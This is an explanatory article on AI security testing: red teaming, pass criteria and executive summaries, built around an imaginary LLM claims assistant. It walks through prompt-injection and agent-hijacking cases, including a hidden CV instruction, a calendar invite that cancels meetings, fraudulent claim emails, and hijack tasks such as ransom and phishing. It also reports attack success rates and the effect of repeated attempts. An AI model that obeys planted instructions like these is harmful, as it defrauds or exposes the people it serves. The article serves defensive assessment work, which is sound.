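# Executive summaries and pass criteria in AI security assessments: what a passing result means

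## What is an AI security assessment, and what can "pass" mean?

An AI security assessment is a structured test of whether an AI system withstands deliberate attack. Testers attack the system within agreed limits, record what they managed to do, and write a report. The report normally opens with an executive summary, a page or two for people who won't read the technical part, and includes a verdict, the overall conclusion, such as "pass".

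Those readers have different decisions to make, so each may take "pass" to mean something different. An executive decides whether the system goes live. A risk owner, the manager who answers for any losses, decides whether to accept the remaining weaknesses or pay to fix them first. A customer decides whether to hand over data. A regulator decides whether the company has met its legal duties. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by the security consultancy NVISO, explains that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs or performance. A cyber insurer decides whether to cover the operator, and at what price.

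### The system under test

An imaginary insurance company has a claims assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads claimants' emails, looks up their policies, and can approve payments of up to 500 euros on its own. Anyone who can email the claims address can attack the assistant without a password, because the model reads the email and its output can trigger a payment.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This design breaks that rule, because a stranger with an email account has no right to approve insurance payments. By David C's reasoning, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, which here means repeatedly approving payments of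 up to 500 euros each.

The target system, which is what the testers assess, is therefore the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and data, in a stated version and configuration. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons for this in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft. An attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product, for instance because a filter catches it. Testers who look only at the model also miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one video-processing application, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary video software. *AI security testing*, the OWASP AI Exchange's guide for security practitioners, recommends sending attacks through the system's own interface, with its filters on and with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions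 as in production.

What counts as a break-in also changes for AI systems. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) describe an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident. The attacker has stolen no credentials and broken into no server, yet the system has failed at its job. The three researchers propose calling this a penetration when an attacker can feasibly cause behaviour that defeats one of the system's purposes, under stated assumptions about the attacker's capabilities. Because this definition requires an attacker, it excludes errors that are worth fixing but that nobody induced, such as the claims assistant misreading a date and overpaying an honest claimant.

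### Penetration tests, red teaming, benchmarks and audits

Four kinds of examination have overlapping names. In a penetration test, experts imitate real attackers to try to get past a system's security features. NIST, the US standards institute, collects seven similar definitions in its glossary entry *penetration testing*. The test is valuable because the tester goes beyond listing possible weaknesses and tries to show that an attacker can use one to achieve something that matters. For the claims assistant, that would be getting a payment approved on a claim that does not exist.

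Red teaming is a broader and vaguer term. NIST (2025) defines it for AI as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published exercises and surveyed the research, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same criticism. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a system was red-teamed unless it also gives the scope.

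A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or attacks with a fixed scoring method, which makes it easy to compare many models. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures only harms that someone has already thought of, while human red teamers can discover new ones and tailor their attacks to a particular product. Much red teaming now runs automatically from large collections of attacks, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such work blurs into benchmarking.

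An audit is a check against stated requirements, often using documents and interviews as evidence. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", because people share less about their weaknesses once they feel audited. An audit can still include red teaming, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends adversarial testing as a core part of any audit for security risks, rather than checklists alone.

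### The vocabulary of attacks and results

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor never to hand out finished essays, and a pupil, who is both the user and the attacker, might get one by posing as a teacher who needs a sample.

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in what the model reads, so that it follows the attacker and not its operator or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The attack works because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text reach the model as one stream, and the model has no built-in way to tell an instruction from a piece of data. (Usage varies: NIST also counts instructions that the user types in,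 as "direct" prompt injection, and calls the planted sort "indirect".)

Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which instructions in the data an AI agent processes make it take harmful actions. An agent here is a model with tools that let it send messages, make bookings, delete data or make payments. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term and reports a set of experiments. In a mild case, a calendar assistant would open an invitation containing the sentence "decline everything on Friday" and follow that instruction.

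An attempt is one run of one attack against the target system, such as sending one such invitation once. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The rule could be that an attempt succeeds if every Friday meeting is gone from the calendar. Someone has to decide beforehand how to score an attempt if the assistant declines only one of those meetings.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful, and the two rates can differ widely. If testers try four goals on the calendar assistant, five times each, and succeed three times, always at the same goal, they have succeeded in 15% of attempts and at 25% of goals. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time,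 and an attacker with up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every scenario had been equally easy and every attempt independent, the rate for 15 attempts would have been about 38%. The lower figure suggests that the successes cluster in scenarios where the model is weak.

### Why an attack fails nine times and works the tenth

Conventional software flaws are easier to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe them as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to grade. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a website's form field. If the site passes the commands to its database, the database runs them, and the engineer repairing the site can enter the same commands and get the same result.

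*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, gave an early account of how language models differ from conventional software. Selvi sent an application an input meant to make it answer "Secure" to any question, but it answered "Insecure". A tester used to SQL injection would have concluded that the application was protected. When Selvi repeated the identical input, it eventually worked.

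To produce text, a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks lower-scoring tokens. A single different token early in an answer can turn a refusal into the start of compliance.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, a model's answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The paper traces the differences to server load. The number of requests a server handles together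 affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding then shifts the results slightly. Rewriting the software to keep the order fixed made all 1,000 answers match, but it ran more slowly. A tester who reaches the model through a provider's interface cannot make that change.

Most such differences are harmless, but some change whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different outcomes (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across combinations. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% did, though some of that was inconsistency in the model that judged the answers. These were plain requests to small models, without any attack, so I would not apply the percentages to a commercial agent. Repetition matters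 for commercial agents too. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model of late 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Suppose a certain email gets a false claim past the claims assistant one time in ten, with each attempt independent of the last. A tester who sends it once has a 90% chance of seeing the attack fail. If an engineer then makes a repair that has no effect, five retests still have a 59% chance of all coming back clean. An attacker who sends ten copies has a 65% chance of getting at least one payment. OWASP AI Exchange therefore calls for each finding on an agent to include the rate at which testers could reproduce it.

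### Four meanings of "pass"

"Pass" can mean that a required control is present. In a NIST guide, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) list verifying compliance and finding vulnerabilities as separate purposes of a security test. For the claims assistant, one requirement might be that the payment software refuses any approval above 500 euros. A tester can check this by bypassing the model and sending the software a request for 501 euros. The test targets the software because, as OWASP AI Exchange warns, a limit that exists only in the model's instructions is not enforced against injection. The result is yes or no, and it doesn't show whether the system would approve a false claim for 499 euros.

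A pass can mean that the testers found nothing above a set severity, such as "high" or "critical". Such a result depends on how thoroughly they tested. NVISO describes a chatbot that was told never to reveal its instructions. Its developers had tested it against known jailbreaks and were satisfied with the coverage, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation the tests didn't include. Much heavier testing reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge to extract a secret from an email-reading assistant, a system similar to the claims assistant. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

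A pass can mean that a measured rate is below a threshold, the number that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. The result then depends on which attempts are counted in the rate. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. With a threshold of 1%, the model would pass on direct attacks but fail on hidden ones, which are the kind that would reach a claims assistant by email. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in real use.

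Finally, a pass can mean that a named person accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and repair. OWASP AI Exchange applies this to prompt injection, where a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. An attack that works can still end in a pass if an alarm goes off and staff respond in time. Two competent managers could decide differently on the same evidence. David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk whatever product a company buys, so someone will have to make this decision. Feffer and colleagues want the threshold of acceptable risk set before testing begins, which would at least stop a manager from adjusting it to suit the result.

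The same system can pass under one criterion and fail under another. Suppose testers send the claims assistant 400 emails with planted instructions, and it approves 12 payments it should have refused.

| Meaning of "pass" | What the company required | What happened | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A required control is present | The payment software refuses anything above 500 euros | It refused every such request | Pass |
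| No finding above a set severity | No finding of "high" or "critical" | One finding, "medium", because no single loss can exceed 500 euros | Pass |
| A measured rate is below a threshold | Fewer than 1% of attempts end in an undue payment | 12 of 400, or 3% | Fail |
| A named person accepts the remaining risk | The head of claims signs | The head of claims wants staff to confirm payments to new bank accounts first | Fail, for now |

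The "medium" rating seems too low. It reflects the cost of one payment, but emails cost almost nothing to send, and at a 3% rate a thousand of them would produce about 30 payments, worth up to 15,000 euros, if nobody noticed. A different assistant could show the opposite pattern, with a rate of 0.2% but no log of its payments, which company policy requires. The head of claims could still decide to sign off on the first system, perhaps for a one-month pilot with total payments capped at 2,000 euros a day, even though its measured rate would remain 3%.

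## What should the summary say about the system's purpose and the risks behind the assessment?

An executive summary should open with what the system does, why the company wanted it tested and how extensive the testing was. Readers can't interpret a result without these facts.

### A published summary without its context

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body, organised a red-teaming exercise on an AI system that answers employees' questions using a company's internal documents. A sample final report from the exercise accompanies the institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), the Japanese edition of its red-teaming guide. The report's one-slide executive summary lists three weaknesses and five possible fixes. The weaknesses are that users can override the system's instructions by prompt injection, the system doesn't filter confidential documents properly, and users can make it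 display its own instructions.

A manager who reads only this slide learns that the system has problems and that the company could do something about them, but not what the system is for, who could attack it, how serious the weaknesses are or how soon to act.

The answers come later in the report. Only employees use the system, and they check its output before anything reaches a customer. No other software acts on that output. The institute rates two of the weaknesses as medium and one as low, describes the system as robust overall, and sees no need for urgent action. Two of the five fixes address the low-rated weakness, which by the institute's own rating needs no action in the current system. The evidence for that weakness is also weaker than the summary suggests. According to the summary slide, users can make the system display its instructions, but the table of results lists this attack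 as only a possible success.

This summary could lead a manager to overreact, and the same wording about another system could lead them to underreact. For the claims assistant, "prompt injection is possible" could mean that strangers can get payments approved, but the sentence would look no more alarming than it does here.

### Purpose, powers and version

What counts as a failure depends on the system's purpose and who uses it. The employees in the Japanese exercise do security work, so the institute wants the system to explain hacking methods when their job requires it. The same answer from a children's homework tutor would be a failure. If the summary leaves out the purpose, a reader may worry about behaviour that the company wants, or overlook behaviour that it can't accept.

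The reader also needs to know whose text reaches the model, which data it can look up, and what it can do without human approval. The claims assistant reads emails from anyone, can look up customers' policies, and can make payments of up to 500 euros without approval. A reader who has never heard of prompt injection can work out from this that a stranger might be able to take money, perhaps repeatedly. If the summary mentions only that the assistant "supports claims handling", the same reader may imagine a tool that drafts notes for staff. What the assistant can do also affects how serious each finding is. OWASP AI Exchange recommends ranking weaknesses in agents partly by how much the agent can do on its own and whether the damage is irreversible.

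The version and configuration let a reader check that the testers attacked the system that is going live. A version number is enough for the summary if the technical part lists the model, instructions, filters and settings behind it. The summary should also mention any difference from the system in normal use, because the testers may have changed something. The annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) allows testers to ask colleagues to switch off monitoring temporarily or ignore alerts, since the attacks may set off many of them. That is reasonable, but such a test can't show whether staff would notice a real attack.

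Testers may also stage part of the situation. In the Japanese exercise, the team assumed that someone had filed a confidential document in the wrong place and that an attacker had added a poisoned one, so that some attacks could succeed. A small note in the report explains this and adds that a real report need not include such a note. Omitting it seems right if a real exercise involves no staging. If the exercise does involve staging, the reader has to know, or "the system doesn't filter confidential documents" will sound as though the company has already misfiled some.

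### The reason for the test and the risks behind it

A summary should name the decision or event that prompted the test. The background slide in the Japanese report describes AI systems becoming larger and more capable and attacks becoming more varied. This applies to nearly every AI system, so it doesn't help a manager decide what to do with the result.

The summary should say why the test was ordered. An insurer might test its claims assistant because it plans to offer the assistant to more customers, because its fraud team has found a suspicious payment, or because its own cyber insurer wants a test every year. In the first case the reader must decide whether to launch, and in the second the reader wants to know whether that kind of fraud still works. The annual test may be much smaller. If the summary omits the reason, a manager could later use the annual test to justify a launch the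 testers never considered.

After giving the reason for the assessment, the summary should describe the few risks that prompted it. Each should fit in a sentence or two that names an attacker, a route, an event and a loss. In the first risk scenario in the Japanese exercise, someone enters a malicious prompt and the system leaks confidential information or behaves inappropriately, which damages the company's reputation, exposes it to legal claims and erodes customers' trust. This falls short because it names no particular attacker and the losses would fit almost any incident.

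The team's planning worksheet lists likely attackers, including disgruntled employees, employees about to leave, and managers curious about other departments. Adding one of them could make the scenario more concrete: "An employee who is about to leave asks the system for summaries of confidential documents, gets them, and takes the company's know-how to a competitor." A manager can picture this and may notice a remedy that has nothing to do with AI, which is to end people's access when they resign.

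If the summary doesn't identify the attacker, readers can't judge how likely the attack is or how skilled the testers needed to be. They need the route to see whether the testers tried the entry point a real attacker would use. The event has to be specific enough for someone to recognise it when it happens, because the pass criterion will depend on it. The risk owner needs to know the loss to judge how much a repair is worth.

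A good team will think of more risks than a summary has room for. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests scoring each risk from 1 to 3 for the feasibility of the attack and from 1 to 3 for its impact, then adding the two. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low. This method is quick, but it can give different risks the same total. In the sample report, the main prompt-injection risks scored 3 for impact and 1 for feasibility, while the document-filtering risks scored 2 for each, so all of them totaled 4. An executive might treat a severe but difficult attack differently from a moderate and easier one. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom see them. It seems safer for the summary to begin with any loss the company couldn't absorb, then add the most likely of the other risks.

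### What the testers left out, and how hard they tried

OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to set a minimum level of coverage before they start, specifying which parts of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. Afterwards they should report every threat category they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". In a system that retrieves documents, an untested route by which documents enter is also a finding, and nobody should assume that it is safe.

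Companies usually give a finding a severity, an owner and a deadline, while a limitation is often a sentence near the back of the report that nobody is responsible for. Suppose the testers never sent the claims assistant an attachment. As a finding, this could read: "We did not test attachments. An attacker could use them to plant instructions. The head of claims will have them tested or blocked before launch." Nobody has tried the attack, so its success rate is unknown and the severity has to depend on what an attacker could gain.

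The rule also removes an incentive to test less. If a company passes whenever its testers report nothing above "medium", it can improve its chances by leaving routes untested. That no longer works once an untested route can itself be a "high" finding.

Testers can report which of the threats and entry points they listed at the start they did not test. This keeps the list of omissions finite, but it will leave out any threat that nobody thought of.

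In the Japanese exercise, the team wrote seven risk scenarios and skipped the fifth, in which an employee reads documents without permission. According to the planning worksheet, this attack probably wasn't feasible because the environment didn't manage access rights, presumably meaning there was no barrier to get around. That may be a good reason to skip the test, but a manager would surely want to know that the system had no such barrier. The executive summary leaves out both the skipped scenario and the reason for skipping it.

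A detailed list of gaps is also useful to attackers. The main volume of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) calls for strict protection of red-teaming reports for this reason. A version for customers can describe a gap in general terms, such as "some file types", but it shouldn't leave the gap out. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, advises publishing results with known limitations and any changes in coverage, because raw numbers alone may mislead.

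The last element is the attack budget, meaning the time, skill, access, money and number of attempts the testers had. Without it, readers can't tell whether "we found nothing serious" follows three weeks of expert work or one afternoon with a free tool.

A single large number isn't enough either. The Japanese team tried about 10,000 prepared prompts, but only on the language model alone. It ran just 100 attack procedures against the complete system, and these produced all seven of its successes and possible successes. A summary that reported "10,000 attacks" would be accurate but misleading. The testers' skill also mattered. They had prepared 61 of the 100 procedures in advance, adapted another 12, and added 27 new ones. The attack that seemed to make the system display its instructions was one of the new ones, so a team that kept to its original procedures would have missed it.

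For attacks that trick a model into misjudging an input, OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers keep searching for as long as a realistic attacker would be able and willing to. In its example, a system estimates a horse's age from a photograph, and the assumed attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days to spare. The tester's first attempts find nothing harmful, so the tester trains a similar model, looks for attacks on that copy, and finds one that would cause unacceptable harm when used on the original. The system fails, although a tester with less time would probably have passed it. If the summary describes both the assumed attacker and the testing effort, a reader can at least ask whether the effort was realistic for that attacker.

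### What the published guides ask for

The guides broadly agree that a team should settle the system's purpose and the risks before the assessment begins, but they call for less of this information in the report.

The Japanese guide is the most detailed. Before the exercise, a written proposal explains why the company needs it, which system the team will attack and what it will cost. The testers then write a results report covering the dates, preconditions, attack routes and scenarios, the evidence for each successful attack, and whether the system's operator noticed. Finally, the managers responsible for the system write a second report on the business impact, the likelihood of each attack and the possible fixes, and present it to executives if necessary.

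The advantage of this division is that the managers know the business better than the testers do. But the managers may want the launch to go ahead, and theirs is the report that executives see. Under the guide, the managers check the testers' report for factual errors. It would be sensible for the testers to check the managers' summary as well.

OWASP (2025), the software-security nonprofit behind the AI Exchange, announced its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) as a risk-based method. The guide advises teams to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data, consider what each one can do, and define their objectives early. It also notes that public-facing applications may be riskier than internal ones. Its quick-start and strategy chapters give only brief advice on reports, which should describe the weaknesses clearly and recommend fixes. Neither chapter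 tells the writer to repeat the system's purpose or the reason for the test.

OWASP has since added a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with eight phases, which appears on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes a phase for evaluation and reporting. In that phase, teams calculate measures such as the attack success rate and the rate of false alarms, and explain the results to executives, engineers and compliance staff. Treating executives as a separate audience is helpful, but a success rate means little to them until they know what the attacker succeeded in doing.

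| Guide | Before the test | In the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Purpose, reason, target system, cost, risk scenarios | Preconditions, routes, successful attacks, business impact, fixes |
| OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | Most important applications, objectives, likely threats | Weaknesses, fixes, whom to alert |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Objectives, threats, minimum coverage | How often each attack works, untested threats |

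Much of what an executive needs is in the middle column, and a writer who follows only the right-hand column will tend to leave it out. This may be what happened in the Japanese summary. A writer could avoid this by drafting the opening from the proposal before testing starts, then adding the actual effort and the gaps after testing. The people who ordered the test could then correct any misunderstanding about its purpose while the plan can still be changed.

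### Two openings for the claims assistant

A summary for the insurer might begin like this:

> Our company uses advanced AI to give customers faster and better service. As part of our commitment to security, independent specialists carried out a comprehensive red-teaming exercise on our AI claims solution, following industry best practice. The exercise covered a wide range of threats, including prompt injection and data leakage. The solution showed a strong overall security posture, and we are addressing a small number of issues.

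Every sentence could be true, but would also fit almost any AI product that handles claims. Readers can't tell that the assistant pays out money, or that anyone with an email account can reach it. "Comprehensive" doesn't tell them how much effort went into the testing, and "a wide range of threats" doesn't tell them which threats, if any, the testers skipped. The summary gives its favourable conclusion before readers know what the testers were looking for.

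A more precise opening takes about 120 words:

> The claims assistant reads claimants' emails, looks up their policies and approves payments of up to 500 euros without human review. The company ordered this test of version 2.3, set up as in normal use, to help it decide in February whether to open the assistant to all home-insurance customers. Two risks prompted the test. A fraudster could hide instructions in an emailed claim that make the assistant pay for damage that never happened. Someone could also impersonate a customer by email and divert a genuine payout, which the company would then have to pay again. Two testers sent 400 attack emails over ten days, without seeing the assistant's instructions. They did not test attachments or attacks spread over several emails.

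This version has hardly any technical terms, and the head of claims can use most of it directly. If the company switches to a new model in January, the version number gives the head of claims a reason to ask whether anyone has repeated the test.

The description of the budget also shows which attackers the test represents. Testers who couldn't see the assistant's instructions were in the position of an outside fraudster. The result is weaker evidence about a former employee who had helped to write those instructions, because that person would know more. A patient fraudster could also work for much longer than the testers' ten days.

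The last sentence may be the most useful. People who claim on home insurance often attach photographs and invoices, so ordinary customers would use the route the testers skipped every day. The head of claims can have attachments tested before the launch, block them for now, or knowingly accept the risk, but would not learn from the first opening that there was a decision to make.

The two risks also show the testers what to count: payments for invented damage, and payouts that go to the wrong person.

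## How does a risk become a criterion that can be measured?

"An attacker could make the assistant disclose customer data" describes a risk, but no test result could show whether the insurer has reduced it enough. To turn the risk into a pass criterion, the insurer first identifies the loss it fears and the event that would cause it. It then describes the attacker and the attacker's access, and chooses a set of attacks to represent them. Finally, it picks a statistic to calculate from the results, a threshold for that statistic, and a decision that follows if the system misses the threshold.

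### From the loss to the set of attacks

Suppose the claims assistant, which can look up customers' policies, also replies to the people who email it. It could then send one customer's data to somebody else. The loss would be the cost of investigating the leak, informing the customer and the authorities, and perhaps paying compensation. If the insurer tests for this risk, the executive summary should list it with the two payment risks.

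That loss may take months to appear, so the testers need an event they can recognise during the test. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague. Suppose a stranger asks about Mrs Novak, and the assistant replies that her claim is still open. The reply reveals that she is a customer with a claim, but not her address or bank details, so testers might disagree about whether the attempt succeeded. A clearer rule is that an attempt succeeds if the reply contains any fact about another customer that the sender's email did not contain. Under this rule, the reply about Mrs Novak counts. The insurer could choose a narrower rule, as long as it does so before the test.

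The attacker here is a stranger with an email account who has never seen the assistant's instructions. A customer's former husband, who knows her date of birth and policy number, is a different attacker and needs separate tests. When one attacker has several routes to the same goal, the easiest matters most. *MATRA* (2026), a method for analysing risks in AI agents, rates each goal by its most likely route, because attackers will take the easiest one.

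Testers can't send every email a stranger might write, so they send a selection, and the selection affects the result. If 100 well-made attack emails produce 4 disclosures, the attack success rate is 4%. If the testers add 300 crude emails that never work, the rate drops to 1%, although the assistant is no more secure. The insurer should therefore agree on the set of attacks, or on rules for building it, before anyone sees a result.

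The insurer should also agree beforehand on what it will do with the result. For example, if the assistant discloses data too often, the insurer could launch it with the policy look-up switched off.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose the testers send 400 emails and get 3 disclosures, a rate of 0.75%. The insurer wants to know how often the assistant would disclose data to real attackers. That true rate is unknown, and 0.75% is only an estimate of it. An estimate is hard to interpret unless somebody has defined what it estimates. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes defining this with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts.

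The first part is the success criteria. Formally, these are a function *s* that takes a harmful request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is unacceptable and 0 if it isn't. This function represents the correct ruling, which the judge in a real test approximates and sometimes gets wrong. A precise rule can still be a bad one, as in the paper's deliberately silly example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unacceptable.

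The second part is a distribution of goals: what attackers want and how often they want it. For the claims assistant, it might be 50% addresses, 30% bank details and 20% claim histories. The requests in the test are supposed to be a sample from this distribution, but the sample can be poor. The Microsoft researchers examined ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly harmful requests. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable, so a model that answers most of the ten may still be safe.

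The third part, the conditions, covers what the attacker knows, what access and resources the attacker has, and whether the attacker can practise on the target system. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack also met set criteria for concealing it. The 464 participants could see the whole conversation. They made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. A fraudster who writes to the insurer sees only the replies, which makes the attack harder. But the insurer would also lose money on a payment that the assistant did not try to hide, so its success criteria should include those payments too.

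With these three parts fixed, the simplest true rate is

α = P[ *s*(response, request) = 1 ],

the probability that the system's response to a request drawn at random from the distribution counts as a success. More attempts give a better estimate of α, but they don't help if α describes the wrong attacker or the wrong event.

Changing the set of attacks changes α even when the model stays the same. In figures that Schneier reproduced in July 2026, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, reported a success rate of 4.8% against Opus 5. By then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests ran with filters that could pass a request to an older model. A buyer with a 3% threshold would have passed Opus 5 in July and failed it in September.

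Test conditions can reverse a ranking of models. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages, where 2.7% of attacks succeeded against it and 3.6% against Claude, but worse in longer conversations, where the rates were 24.7% and 16.2%. The difference matters for an assistant that answers email, because an attacker can write back.

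Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 vary even more. Without extra safeguards against prompt injection, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.07% of attempts when the model was operating a computer through its screen, and a stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts when it was writing code. In the coding test, a security filter sent about 64% of requests to an older model, and every successful attack was on that older model. Customers get the filter and both models together, so a rate for the target system has to include the older model's failures. With the extra safeguards on, the success rate in the coding test fell to 12.8%.

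### One attempt or many

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the insurer wants that chance to be no more than 5%, the success rate per attempt can be no higher than about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A threshold of "1%" could therefore be strict or very lax, depending on whether it applies to all 100 attempts together or to each one.

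Researchers have confused the two statistics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-analyses a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. One method added a computed string of characters to each harmful request and collected one response. The judge counted 31% of these responses as successful. The other method left the requests unchanged but varied the model's settings, collected 392 responses to each request, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. Its success rate was 89%. The original study concluded that the second method was more effective.

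A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the second method had a large advantage. The Microsoft researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They don't conclude that the first method is better, because testing that would require giving it 392 attempts too.

They also tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests from another study, unmodified, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output unusually random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as successful. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,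 and they can't be applied to current models. But they suggest that some elaborate attacks owed much of their success to the number of attempts.

The high temperature isn't essential. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to the same older model at a common default temperature of 0.8. With one attempt each, no request succeeded. With 100 attempts each, half succeeded according to a judge that looked at the content of the answer, and all succeeded according to a cruder judge that only searched for refusal phrases. In another experiment, on a different older model, one jailbreak method led a second by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five responses per request, which also meant cutting the first method from five parallel searches to one, the first method fell 50 points behind.

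Buyers often can't convert one statistic into the other because the developer publishes only one. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four large developers had published by spring 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of attacks on its model rose with repeated attempts.

The formula isn't a reliable substitute for such data, because successes tend to cluster in weak scenarios, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

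The effect of repeated attempts depends on how successes are clustered across scenarios. Suppose 20% of single attempts succeed on average. If attempts always succeed in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the attacker still succeeds in only 20% of scenarios after 50 attempts at each. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success in every scenario, 50 attempts will break practically all of them. Real systems fall between these extremes, so applying the formula to an average rate tends to overstate the danger in a randomly chosen scenario.

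That is only mildly reassuring, since attackers don't choose at random. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a very small open model followed planted instructions about half the time with one wording and 4% of the time with another. An attacker who knows this will use the better wording, and by the study's estimate would succeed 94% of the time by sending the same text ten times. Testers should report the success rate for the most effective type of attack as well as the average. They should also measure that rate again on fresh attempts, because chance probably raised the top score a little in the first test.

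The right statistic depends on whether each further success adds to the loss. A password has to leak only once, so the relevant statistic is the chance of at least one success. Every undue payment costs money, so the insurer needs the expected number of them, which is the rate per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Each disclosure of customer data may also harm a different customer, so a rate per attempt suits disclosures better than the chance of at least one success.

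### Averages over unequal tasks

An average can also hide which attacks succeed. In CAISI's hijacking experiment of January 2025, attackers tried to make the agent do one of five things:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
- send a stranger a security code used for logging in
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom

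Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%, because some tasks were much harder than others. The malicious program task had a high success rate, while the file theft task had a low one.

If the harmless email and the ransom demand had swapped success rates, the user would be far worse off, but the average would still be 57%. An engineer who blocked the harmless emails could even improve the average while the malicious program became slightly easier to install. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. For the same reason, the insurer should set a separate criterion for each risk instead of combining, say, disclosures of bank details and rude replies in one rate.

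### Where the threshold comes from

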